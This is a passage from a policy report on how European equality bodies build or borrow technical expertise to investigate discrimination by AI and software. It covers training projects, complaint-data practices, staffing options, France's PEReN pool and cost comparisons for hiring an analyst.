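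But the Institute would have needed some technical knowledge to get a useful test. It would have had to read the reports, explain what they lacked, and then make sure that the market surveillance authority tested the software with real webcams, not on photographs as RTL News had done. The authority might have thought of this itself, but its staff would not have known about the student's lamp, or why it mattered, unless somebody had told them.

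European officials have been drafting guidance on what "close involvement" in a test means. According to IHREC, under the 2025 draft the authority would consult the equality body on the test plan, share detailed results with it and deal with a contact person there. IHREC wanted equality bodies to take part at every stage. Under either version, if the contact person is a lawyer with no technical training, they could approve a bad plan, and the equality body would then find it hard to criticise the result.

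A test of the product may also not show what a court needs to know about a particular employer. The recruitment program may treat men and women alike at the cut-off the provider recommends. If the parcel company interviews only the highest-scoring applicants, it may still reject far more women, and the test may miss this, just as New York's audits can miss a gap near the top of the scores. An investigator needs the company's own applicant records to find it. An equality body can get those records under Article 8, but the market surveillance authority may have no reason to ask for them.

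Market surveillance authorities also have other work, and the AI Act sets no fixed deadline for a test, so a "reasonable time" could be long. IHREC asked for outer limits and a faster procedure for urgent cases, since people may be losing jobs or benefits during the delay. The authorities may also lack the expert staff they are required to have. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because national authorities were not ready, so equality bodies would be unwise to assume that those authorities will soon have specialists to spare.

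The biggest weakness of the argument is that many systems fall outside it. Equality bodies cannot use Article 77 to demand tests of fixed rules or of programs that are not high-risk. Private companies' older systems may also remain outside the Act for years. For all these systems, an equality body has only its own powers and whatever technical help it can arrange.

Market surveillance authorities could therefore make it unnecessary for an equality body to employ specialists in testing AI, but the body would still need someone who can recognise a suspicious figure, ask for a missing one, and check that a test plan fits the complaint. This person could be a statistician or a lawyer with some training, which equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal have tried to give their existing staff. The work would probably take days rather than months in most cases. But this person would need to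 be available from the start, because an equality body has to understand the provider's file before it can explain why it wants a test.

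## Belgium, Finland and Portugal: training existing staff

Three equality bodies have tried to gain technical knowledge mainly by training people rather than hiring analysts: Unia in Belgium, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman in Finland and the Commission for Citizenship and Gender Equality (CIG) in Portugal. From 2024 to 2026, the EU and the Council of Europe ran a joint project to help these bodies deal with discrimination by software that public authorities use.

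### The project and its courses

CIG's *Concurso para consultoria* (2024) announced a 24-month project funded by the Technical Support Instrument, an EU programme that helps national administrations carry out reforms. The Council of Europe co-funded and ran the project, which began in Lisbon in September 2024 and closed with an event in Brussels in September 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *Upholding equality and non-discrimination by Equality bodies*, the project was meant to enable the three institutions to detect discrimination by AI systems, help its victims and advise governments. The page does not give the project's budget, so it is unclear how many analysts' salaries the same money would have paid.

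Much of the expertise came from outside consultants, whom the Council of Europe recruited on two-year contracts. One of them, Ylja Remmits, helped write the courses. According to the programme of the closing event, the Council of Europe's *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), she had previously managed projects at Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation that helps governments assess algorithms.

In the report Xenidis wrote for the project, the Council of Europe thanks nine employees of the three equality bodies: Nele Roekens, Nadine Brauns and Thelma Raes at Unia; Tiina Valonen and Ville Rantala at the Finnish Ombudsman's office; and Carla Peixe, Ana Martinho Fernandes, Alexandra Andrade and Susana Miguel at CIG. Valonen heads a unit and Martinho Fernandes directs strategy and planning, which suggests that these employees are managers more than analysts, though some of the others may have technical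 training.

Most of the people on Finland's courses worked outside the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman's office. Fifty-eight employees of equality bodies and regulators signed up for the first course in April 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Equality bodies and regulators getting equipped with AI knowledge and anti-discrimination tools* (2025). With a second course in January 2026, the organisers aimed to reach 140 people, according to the Council of Europe's *Building AI literacy and anti-discrimination capacities in Finnish public administration* (2026). The Ombudsman has around 40 employees, so even if all of them enrolled, at least 100 of the 140 places would go to other people.

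The Belgian course had eight modules, three of them on Belgian law and cases. About 100 people attended its opening in October 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Public authorities getting equipped with AI knowledge and non-discrimination tools in Belgium* (2025). The Council of Europe's *New edition of AI and anti-discrimination training course for public authorities* later reported that 68 people had completed the previous edition, presumably this one.

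In Portugal, about 80 people attended the opening of a six-module course that same month, according to CIG's *Formação em inteligência artificial e não discriminação inicia em Lisboa* (2025). A second edition began in March 2026. The Council of Europe's *Tackling algorithmic discrimination* (2026) gives a target of about 170 people for the series, including staff of civil society organisations.

Training outsiders can still help an equality body. A benefits office might ask a supplier better questions before buying a program, and a regulator who notices a suspicious test result might pass it on. But this training doesn't give Unia anyone who can analyse the records of a benefits office that refuses to admit a problem.

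The project also produced a step-by-step method for caseworkers to recognise that a complaint may involve AI, investigate it and decide which remedy to seek. Staff of equality bodies and human rights institutions tried out a draft in April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026), and the final version has since appeared. The method could be very useful to a lawyer who has never had such a case, but it could also go unused, as did the workbook that New York's consumer department had for its hiring-software cases.

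### What Xenidis found in the three countries

Three consultants, one for each country, wrote the analysis behind Xenidis's findings. The full analysis is confidential, and her report only summarises it. The report also draws on interviews with experts from public and private organisations in late 2024 and early 2025, though its acknowledgements don't include the number of interviews. The project's companion guide, *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025), draws on five interviews with people from equality bodies and civil society.

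This is fairly weak evidence about the capacity of three institutions. Outsiders cannot check how the consultants judged it, and equality bodies have an obvious interest in describing their resources as too small. The summaries contain more detail about the software that public authorities use, which matters just as much because it determines what the equality bodies need to know.

Belgian public authorities use AI in policing, finance, employment and education, but they have no general duty to register it, so nobody has a complete list. Oversight is split between federal, regional and community authorities. Xenidis reports that equality bodies and supervisory authorities lack the money, staff and technical resources for cases about automated decisions.

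Unia has nevertheless supported such a case, in which a disabled person and an accessibility campaign group sued over the Brussels parking agency's scan cars, which read number plates automatically. A court ruled on their claim of indirect discrimination in 2022. A lawyer can understand the fault at issue without seeing any code. A disabled person's parking card belongs to the person, not the car, so a system that checks only plates can fine somebody who is entitled to park.

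Finnish authorities have made automated decisions for many years, for example in migration and policing, but they use AI mostly to draft documents and take notes. Finnish law allows an automated decision only if a person has written the rules in advance and an official has already made any individual judgement the case requires. Authorities must tell people when software has made a decision about them, and publish general information about automated decision-making on their websites.

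These rules remove much of the technical difficulty for the Finnish Ombudsman. An investigator can ask for the decision rules and read them, as in the credit-scoring case, and a complainant should already know that software was involved. The office may need someone to measure how the decision rules affect different groups, but for most of these decisions it does not need a machine-learning expert. This could change, since several authorities are testing AI for other tasks.

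Portugal's public procurement website lists 119 AI-related contracts since 2009, nearly half of them signed in 2023 and 2024. In the best-known dispute, the airline TAP used an algorithm in 2021 to choose up to 500 employees for dismissal. The algorithm scored employees on criteria such as productivity, absence, experience and cost, but TAP did not disclose how much each criterion counted. In 2023 a Lisbon court ruled the dismissals unlawful in a case about 23 of the employees.

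The absence criterion could have disadvantaged women who had taken parental leave or people with a chronic illness, depending on which absences TAP counted. An analyst with the weights and the staff records could recalculate the scores without those absences and see who would have kept their job. But Xenidis notes that CIG has no power to investigate or go to court, and Portugal had left it off the list of authorities with Article 77 powers. A statistician at CIG could not have obtained TAP's weights, so CIG would benefit more from new powers than from technical training.

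### Finding patterns in complaints

Organising the complaints it already has is a useful technical task that an equality body can do without new powers. Unia received 7,577 reports of discrimination in one year, up from 6,706 the year before, and opened 1,831 cases, according to The Brussels Times' *Unia reports keep rising*. Staff can't remember that many reports, so they need to be able to search them to notice patterns.

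Suppose an equality body of about this size opens 1,800 cases a year. The question about software is an optional box on the fourth page of its intake form. Sixty cases involve software, but busy caseworkers tick the box in only 15. Managers would conclude that software plays a part in less than 1 per cent of cases, when the true figure is above 3 per cent, and might reasonably decide they have no work for an analyst.

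A better form would put the question on the first page and require an answer of yes, no or don't know. An empty box can mean any of these, or that the caseworker did not get to page four. Because complainants rarely know whether software was involved, the form should also ask about signs of it, such as whether the refusal arrived within seconds or in the middle of the night, and whether the letter mentioned a score. Caseworkers could correct the answer once the organisation has replied. They should also record the supplier's name, since complaints about different employers may concern the same recruitment program.

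Repeat complaints about one organisation are hard to find if caseworkers type its name by hand. The Belgian finance ministry is *SPF Finances* in French and *FOD Financiën* in Dutch, and people abbreviate or misspell both. A search for identical names would treat each version as a separate organisation. A search for similar spellings would catch the typing errors but probably wouldn't link the French name to the Dutch one.

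The simplest solution is to record each organisation's official registration number, which the form can look up when a caseworker types the name. For old records, an employee can convert the names to lower case, remove punctuation and abbreviations such as "Ltd", use a program to find pairs of similar names, and check each pair by eye. The equality body can then produce a monthly list of complaints by organisation, protected characteristic and type of decision.

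Such a list could show that five caseworkers have each handled two or three complaints about the same bank, all involving customers with foreign names. Each complaint might have seemed to be the fault of one rude employee, but together they would be a good reason to ask the bank how it decides which accounts to block.

Someone with basic statistical training should read the list, because large organisations attract more complaints. A bank with 3 million customers and 12 complaints has 4 complaints per million customers. A lender with 60,000 customers and 6 complaints has 100 per million, even though it is lower on the list.

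Sudden increases in complaints can also mislead. If a benefits office normally receives one complaint a month and complaints arrive independently, chance alone would produce six or more in a month about once in 1,700 months. But an equality body that monitors 500 such offices should expect this to happen at one of them every three or four months. News coverage can also cause a sudden rise in complaints about something that has gone on for years.

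Even a real pattern in complaints does not prove discrimination, because most victims never complain and those who do are not a representative sample. Its main use is to show where an inquiry should start. In Belgium it may also help in court. Belgian courts distrust evidence gathered proactively for a lawsuit, and an equality body could argue that people sent in these complaints without being asked.

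None of this requires knowledge of AI. An employee comfortable with databases could probably redesign the form and clean several years of records in a few weeks, with a lawyer's help on the questions and on who may see such sensitive data. Equinet found in 2021 that most equality bodies already recorded a minimal set of information about every complaint. Its working group on data then produced practical advice for the whole network, *Minimal Guidelines on Improving Complaints Data Collection by Equality Bodies* (Ujházyová, Banjac and colleagues, 2023). If equality bodies added the same question about software to this common set, Equinet could add up the answers to learn how often such cases arise across Europe.

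### How many equality bodies have technical staff?

No reliable current figure seems to exist. The starting point is still the survey behind *Regulating for an Equal AI* (Allen and Masters, 2020), a study for Equinet. Thirty of Equinet's then 49 members replied in 2019. The 19 that did not may well have been less active, since an office with no AI projects has little to report. Allen and Masters also discussed the results with members at meetings in Paris, Brussels and Berlin.

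That survey is seven years old, and equality bodies have become much more active since. According to Equinet's *Artificial Intelligence and Equality*, the network held online training on AI in 2021 and a legal clinic on two cases in 2022. In 2023 it organised a visit to the French Defender of Rights to study how data protection law can help. Since 2022 it has had a working group of AI experts from equality bodies, moderated by a member of the Defender's staff. This is good evidence of interest, but an equality body's AI expert can easily be a lawyer who knows the AI Act well and has never analysed a dataset.

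Equinet could send all its members a short email asking whether anyone in their office could take a file of 100,000 decisions, compare the results for men and women, and explain what is missing from the data. The EU's new indicators will not provide this information, because they count employees without recording their professions. A survey of job titles would not be enough either, since it would miss a social scientist who has done statistics for years.

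### What does training achieve?

In its general description of the courses, the Council of Europe promises only "initial expertise" and says participants should learn how AI can lead to discrimination, which laws apply, and how to give guidance on preventing it. The descriptions of the national courses mention laws, institutions and case studies, but no practice with data. One Belgian participant praised the course as "a panorama of applicable norms and institutions". This knowledge is useful to a lawyer, but it would not have helped anyone spot a mistake in an odds ratio.

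The published results are attendance figures, certificates and favourable comments. No published evaluation appears to have measured whether participants recognised more cases, asked for better evidence or won more often. Another Belgian participant expected the course to help with monitoring AI in administrative procedures, but nobody seems to have checked whether it did.

In Finland, the second course started nine months after the first, so the organisers could have run a simple test. Just before the second course began, they could have given both groups the same 20 invented complaints and counted how many of the cases involving software each group recognised. A better result for the first group would suggest that the course worked and that people remembered it. The comparison would be imperfect because the keenest people may have enrolled first, but it would still be much better evidence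 of learning than a certificate.

Without such a test, one can only judge what the courses could plausibly achieve. The most valuable result would be a caseworker who suspects that a rejection email came from a program and asks for the right records before the company deletes them. This takes awareness more than mathematical skill, and a two- or three-month course should be long enough to teach it.

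A trained lawyer should also be able to brief an expert. If an equality body asks a statistician only whether the parcel company's software is biased, it may receive a long, expensive report that answers the wrong question. A better brief would ask for the interview rates of men and women in each job over the past year, the number of applicants whose sex is unknown, and the same rates without the deduction for career breaks. A lawyer who has worked through a few cases could write this brief without knowing how to do the calculations.

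Xenidis lists questions that equality bodies should ask about the technical standards for AI, such as which measures of fairness the standards use, how they define groups, and how much remaining risk they accept. A lawyer can learn to ask these questions in an afternoon course, but learning to recognise a poor answer takes longer. Xenidis concludes that equality bodies "may have to seek new expertise, know-how and resources".

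Other tasks require skills that almost no short course can teach. When French campaigners requested information about the program that scores family-benefit recipients for fraud risk, they received the source code of earlier versions and a partly redacted list of variables. A trained lawyer could object to the redactions and the age of the code, but somebody would have to read the code, run it on invented families and compare the scores to find out how the program scored single parents.

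Training could also make an equality body worse at handling such cases if it creates false confidence. A lawyer who has learned what an error rate is may accept a supplier's figures without asking how the supplier measured them, where an untrained colleague might have called an expert. The courses should therefore teach people when to get help. In Portugal, however, Xenidis found that equality bodies had few ways to engage anyone with enough technical knowledge of AI.

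## Ways to staff and pay for technical work

A trained lawyer can recognise a case that needs an analyst, but somebody still has to do the analysis. Shrishak and Pénicaud advise equality bodies to hire technologists, including data scientists, and pay them competitively. Failing that, an equality body should at least have someone who can choose and work with outside experts, such as university researchers or specialists at a market surveillance authority. After its childcare inquiry, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights would ideally like to both train its lawyers and hire data scientists.

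Even the second-best option requires a staff member with technical knowledge, so the choice is how much of the analysis that person does. The guidelines don't include the cost of each arrangement or the number of cases that would justify it.

### Six arrangements

The starting times in this table are rough estimates for a public institution that has to follow recruitment and procurement rules.

| Arrangement | Most useful for | Work can start | Who controls the work | Main loss when it ends |
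|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent employee | Short questions, complaints data, following up old cases | After 3 to 6 months of recruitment, then the same day | The equality body | Memory of earlier cases |
| Hire for one project | A single large inquiry | After 2 to 4 months | The equality body | The person who can defend the figures |
| Contracted expert | Specialist tests, evidence for court | After 1 to 3 months | The equality body, through its brief | Code and notes, unless the contract covers them |
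| University partner | Questions that need new methods | After several months | Shared with the researchers | The researchers' attention |
| Shared pool | Tests of large platforms, reusable tools | When the pool has room | Whoever sets the pool's priorities | Little, if the pool survives |
| Lawyers trained to direct experts | Spotting cases, writing briefs | Straight after training | The equality body | Skills they rarely practise |

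Permanent employees are most useful for questions too small to justify a contract. A caseworker who wonders whether "80 per cent accurate for both sexes" is reassuring can ask a colleague and get an answer within hours. If getting an answer required a contract, the caseworker would probably never ask. However, a lone analyst has nobody to check the calculations, so even an equality body with its own analyst should pay an outsider to review important results.

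An analyst hired for one project may leave too early, even when the project seems ideal for such a hire, as the Dutch childcare inquiry does. If the Institute had hired an analyst for 18 months when that inquiry began in spring 2021, the analyst would have left in autumn 2022, soon after publication and two years before the sixth judgment. An equality body that uses this arrangement should agree in advance to pay the analyst for a few days' work whenever somebody disputes the figures.

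Contractors can bring rare skills, such as testing face detection, which a small institution might need only once in five years. They may also work for the companies that equality bodies investigate, so the contract should require them to disclose other clients. It should also entitle the equality body to the code, the cleaned data and a written record of every decision about missing values. Without these, the equality body may have to pay the same contractor again to repeat the calculation.

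Universities can be cheaper, and a court may value their independence. Shrishak and Pénicaud mention AI Equality by Design, a project in which professors advised on cases of AI and discrimination. They add that equality bodies may need money from governments, research programmes or litigation funds to obtain such advice or expert evidence. Researchers also have reasons to prefer questions that will produce a publishable article, and comparing two interview rates won't produce one, even if a complainant urgently needs the answer.

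### Experts appointed by a court

Sometimes a judge appoints the expert, which should make the result look more impartial than a report from an expert Unia has hired. But Unia objects that court-appointed data experts cause delay.

The delay could frustrate the complainant and lead to the loss of evidence. If a court appoints an expert eight months after a rejection, the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs will have passed, and the company may have lawfully deleted the logs the expert needs. As soon as the equality body receives a complaint, it should therefore identify the relevant records and ask the company to preserve them.

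An equality body can also save time by giving the judge questions as precise as those it would give its own expert, so that the court's expert can start as soon as the data arrive. Someone with technical knowledge therefore needs to help write those questions before the court's expert begins.

### PEReN: a pool inside the French government

The French government created PEReN, its centre of expertise for digital regulation, in August 2020 to help public authorities that regulate online platforms. The culture ministry (Ministère de la Culture) says it has about 20 data scientists with doctorates or engineering degrees. Parliament gave independent authorities, including the Defender of Rights, access to PEReN in late 2021. According to PEReN's *Rapport d’activité 2022*, every authority that was offered access accepted.

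These authorities don't pay for the help. PEReN received start-up money from a ministerial fund and France's economic recovery plan, but it had no budget line of its own in 2022 or 2023. The economy ministry's enterprise directorate paid for its staff and running costs. European contributions add a little, and the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2026) allows them to cover staff travel for PEReN's projects.

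The payroll of a comparable employer gives a rough estimate of PEReN's cost. The French telecoms regulator, Arcep (2026), had a payroll of €17 million for 187 staff in 2025, or about €91,000 each. At that rate, 20 data scientists would cost about €1.8 million a year. PEReN's *Rapport d’activité 2023* counts 70 projects launched that year, so the average project cost roughly €26,000 in salaries. These figures are approximate because data scientists may earn more than Arcep's average employee and some projects last longer than a year.

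Users of a free service compete for its staff's time. PEReN and its partners suspended some projects in 2022, partly because other work had become more important, and deferred others in 2023. A delay may do little harm to a study of mobile applications, but an equality body may have a complainant waiting or a court deadline to meet. The lack of a budget line makes this worse, because a pool with uncertain funding can't easily promise another institution 40 days of work next year. PEReN asked for its own resources in its 2022 report and repeated the request almost word for word a year later.

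In 2023, the PEReN pool gave the Defender of Rights technical support on discrimination that platforms' algorithms might cause, for example through recommendations and advertising. The subject closely matches that of the Defender's 2025 decision on Facebook's job advertisements, but PEReN named no platform, so it is unclear whether its support contributed to that decision. Because some of PEReN's projects are highly confidential, outsiders can't tell how much it has done for the Defender.

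PEReN has built tools for other regulators that an equality body with 30 staff would not build alone. For Arcom, the media regulator, it built a program that checks whether video services promote French and European works, allowing for the different recommendations each customer sees. An equality body could use a similar program to create matching accounts for men and women and record which job advertisements each account receives. For CNIL, the data protection authority, PEReN turned an early prototype into a tool that measures misleading cookie banners on a very large number of websites.

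PEReN has also trained the transport regulator to develop and maintain software for comparing travel routes, though the software still relies on PEReN's data-collection service. The pool continues to take on new subjects, such as the energy consumption of AI models, which it worked on with Arcep in 2025. Arcep published the results in May 2026 (Arcep, 2026).

### Who controls the pool?

PEReN answers jointly to the ministers responsible for the economy, communication and digital affairs. The enterprise directorate, which pays PEReN's staff, also has the job of promoting innovation and entrepreneurship in France. These ties matter little when the Defender of Rights investigates an American platform, but much more when it investigates a promising French company or a ministry that uses software to choose which benefit recipients to check.

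PEReN's work for the Defender shouldn't depend on ministers choosing not to interfere, though nothing suggests that any minister has. Shrishak and Pénicaud say such cooperation needs clear rules to protect an equality body's independence and make sure the pool meets its needs, but they don't say what the rules should be.

A written agreement could let the equality body choose the question, own the results and publish them without a minister's approval. The analysts could keep the case secret from the ministries they also advise, and the pool could reserve a minimum number of days each year. For an investigation of the government itself, the equality body would still be better off with money for an outside expert.

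The French government obtained CNIL's opinion on a decree amending the rules on how PEReN collects data, and PEReN has to report on its experiments to Parliament and CNIL. These controls protect the people whose data PEReN uses, but they don't stop a ministry from giving the Defender's project the lowest priority.

An authority that uses a pool can also hire its own technical staff. The French competition authority, Autorité de la concurrence, set up a digital unit with data scientists in September 2020, just after the government created PEReN. The unit can decide which problems to send to PEReN and assess the results. But the competition authority has about 200 employees, so it can keep such a unit busy much more easily than most equality bodies could.

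### Could equality bodies share with data protection authorities?

A pool can also operate at the EU level. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has a support pool of experts whose projects include a tool for auditing websites. Shrishak and Pénicaud cite the tool as a model for equality bodies, which could develop investigation software together. They also recommend open-source complaint-handling software that each institution can adapt.

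This would work well for common tasks such as cleaning complaint records, comparing selection rates and calculating how many people a test needs. Sharing the analysts is harder. If Equinet's 47 members each paid €4,100 a year, they could fund two analysts. If each analyst had 160 days a year for members' cases, each member would get less than seven days, enough for three short questions but not for an investigation. The analysts would also have to read records in more than 20 languages.

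The proportion of technical staff that suits a data protection authority may not suit an equality body. Many data protection authorities already had technical experts when Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2018, but they regularly deal with security breaches, encryption and online tracking, while an equality body might see a few software cases a year. If a data protection authority had 20 technical specialists among 200 staff, an equality body with 30 people would need three to match that proportion, but it might not have enough work for one.

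Equality bodies may find it more practical to borrow technical expertise from data protection authorities than to build similar teams of their own. In France, the Defender of Rights sits on the board of CNIL, the data protection authority, and learns of every case that CNIL receives. Norway's equality body has worked with the data protection authority in a scheme for testing AI under supervision. Britain's equality commission, which has had little money to spare, joined the data protection regulator in a challenge on bias in higher education, finance, healthcare and recruitment, funded by the science ministry. Such projects give lawyers regular contact with technical staff, but they don't entitle an equality body to those staff members' time.

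### A budget for an equality body with 30 staff

Suppose an equality body with 30 staff opens 600 cases a year, of which 20 involve software. Three of these need an investigation with 20 days of technical work each, and ten raise a technical question that takes two days each to answer. Lawyers can handle the other seven without help. The technical work comes to 80 days a year.

Arcep's average of €91,000 is a reasonable starting point for a permanent analyst's salary and employer contributions. Adding €5,000 for recruitment and training brings the yearly cost to €96,000. That is about 4 per cent of the payroll if the other staff cost about €75,000 each. After holidays, meetings and training, the analyst could spend around 160 days a year on technical work.

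We assume a contractor charges €900 a day including tax. Each job also takes about five days of a lawyer's time, costing about €2,000, to find the expert, agree a contract, write the brief and check the result. An investigation that takes the contractor 20 days therefore costs €20,000, and a short question that takes two days costs €3,800.

| Investigations | Short questions | Days of technical work | Cost of contracts | Cost of a permanent post |
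|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30 | €39,000 | €96,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 80 | €98,000 | €96,000 |
| 6 | 15 | 150 | €177,000 | €96,000 |

On these assumptions, a permanent analyst becomes cheaper than contractors at about three investigations and ten short questions a year. This work takes only half of the analyst's time, and the analyst could spend the rest improving the complaints database. A permanent post can cost less even when it is not fully used because contractors charge more per day and each contract requires paperwork.

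The threshold depends heavily on the contractors' day rate. With the same ten short questions, the permanent post becomes cheaper only at five investigations if contractors charge €600 a day. If they charge €1,200, they cost as much as the post at two investigations. The threshold also depends on the official's pay. On the French budget that funds PEReN's staff, a new graduate-level official cost about €59,000 in 2025 and one in the top grade about €99,000, excluding state pension contributions. Replacing Arcep's average with these figures moves the threshold to two investigations for the new official and four for the top-grade one.

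Before creating a post, an equality body could try to make contracts cheaper. A single agreement with a university or consultancy, under which staff can order work as they need it, might cut the cost of paperwork from €2,000 to €500 per job. A permanent post would then become cheaper than contracts at four investigations instead of three. Staff could also ask small questions more easily, which is probably worth more than the saving.

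A half-time analyst would cost about €50,000, less than contracting out one investigation and ten short questions. Few good candidates may want a half-time job, but two small public institutions could share a full-time analyst. They would need to agree whose work comes first when both have a deadline.

Computing costs hardly affect the comparison. In the Dutch inquiry, 50 numbers on each of the 664,036 parents in 2018 would have taken up about a quarter of a gigabyte, which any modern laptop can handle. An equality body might spend €6,000 on two encrypted computers and backup storage, which is €2,000 a year over three years. It would need the same equipment if a contractor worked on its premises. Protecting the data is harder than processing them. Shrishak and Pénicaud don't consider American companies' cloud services secure enough for complaints and personal data, because American law can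 give the authorities access.

### Would the money help more people if it paid for caseworkers?

An equality body exists to help victims of discrimination, and many victims need someone to answer their call more than they need a data analyst. The €96,000 for an analyst would pay for about 1.3 caseworkers at €75,000 each. If each handles 50 cases a year, about 65 more people would get help. Governments have a legal duty to fund equality bodies properly, but a body whose budget is too small still has to choose how to spend it.

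The analyst's work has to be valuable enough to justify turning those people away. At the parcel company, 40 more women would have got interviews without the deduction for career breaks. Two successful cases like this would benefit 80 women in the first year, and more in later years if the companies didn't bring the rule back. Most of these women would never have approached a caseworker, because they had only a rejection email.

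This comparison overstates the value of the analyst's work, though. An interview is worth less than a job or compensation. The company interviews only 400 people, so 40 men would lose their places, even if they had gained them through an unlawful rule. Some investigations will also find nothing or end in a recommendation that the company ignores.

If complainants already wait months for a first reply and only two or three cases a year involve software, the equality body should hire a caseworker rather than an analyst. An analyst would only find more problems that nobody had time to pursue. An equality body that already spends nearly €100,000 a year on technical contracts could hire an analyst without cutting spending on caseworkers. The decision is harder for an equality body that spends nothing on technical work because it never recognises the need. It could start by improving its intake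 form and setting aside €20,000 for one investigation, then use a year's experience to decide whether to create an analyst post.

### Can AI do the analyst's work?

Current AI models write and check analysis code well, which weakens the case for hiring someone mainly to program. A lawyer can describe a table of applicants and ask a model for a program that compares interview rates by sex and job, calculates the uncertainty and lists missing data. The model can explain each step and test the program on invented applicants.

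The lawyer can do this without sending anyone's personal data to an AI company, by giving the model the column names and a few invented rows, then running the finished program on a secure computer that holds the real records. If the model has to read the actual complaints, for example to find signs of software in free text, the equality body can run an openly available model on its own hardware. Such a model may be weaker than the best commercial ones but can still be good enough to sort complaints. Shrishak and Pénicaud accept that equality bodies may use AI to detect patterns in complaints, provided they choose, test and introduce the tools carefully.

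AI can also check an analyst's work. A model asked to review the Dutch Institute's report would probably have flagged that an odds ratio can't be below 0. This is a cheap safeguard for an analyst who works alone, though it shouldn't replace a human reviewer in an important case.

However, a program can run without errors and still give the wrong answer because nobody asked what the data meant. Suppose an authority checked 100 of 1,000 people of Dutch origin. Its file on 1,000 people of foreign origin shows 100 who were checked, 500 who were not and 400 with an empty field. If an empty field means "not checked", both groups have a rate of 10 per cent. If it means that nobody recorded whether the person was checked, the known rate for people of foreign origin is 100 out of 600, or nearly 17 per cent. A good model may flag the empty fields, but only the authority's staff can explain what they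 mean, and someone has to press the staff for an answer.

A person also has to defend the result in court. The other side will ask why the equality body compared these groups, left out those records and chose that year, and "the AI suggested it" is not an answer. The equality body should keep the original file unchanged, save the exact program and check that running it again gives the same figures. Staff should also compare a random sample of records with the original documents. If 2 per cent of the records are wrong, checking 150 by hand gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. A careful lawyer can do this checking without knowing how to program.

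AI would save only part of the time in an investigation. Suppose six of the 20 days go on obtaining and understanding the records, eight on cleaning and analysing them, and six on writing the report and answering the other side. If AI cuts the eight days to two, the investigation takes 14 days, and a contractor who passes on the saving would charge €12,600 instead of €18,000. With ten short questions a year, a permanent post would then become cheaper than a contractor at four investigations a year instead of three. AI therefore makes it easier for a small equality body to manage without a full-time analyst.

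The organisations that an equality body investigates can use AI models too. A company that once sent a two-page denial can now produce a 60-page statistical report in an afternoon. A model can help the equality body find mistakes in the report, but if the company left out some applicants, someone has to notice and demand their records.
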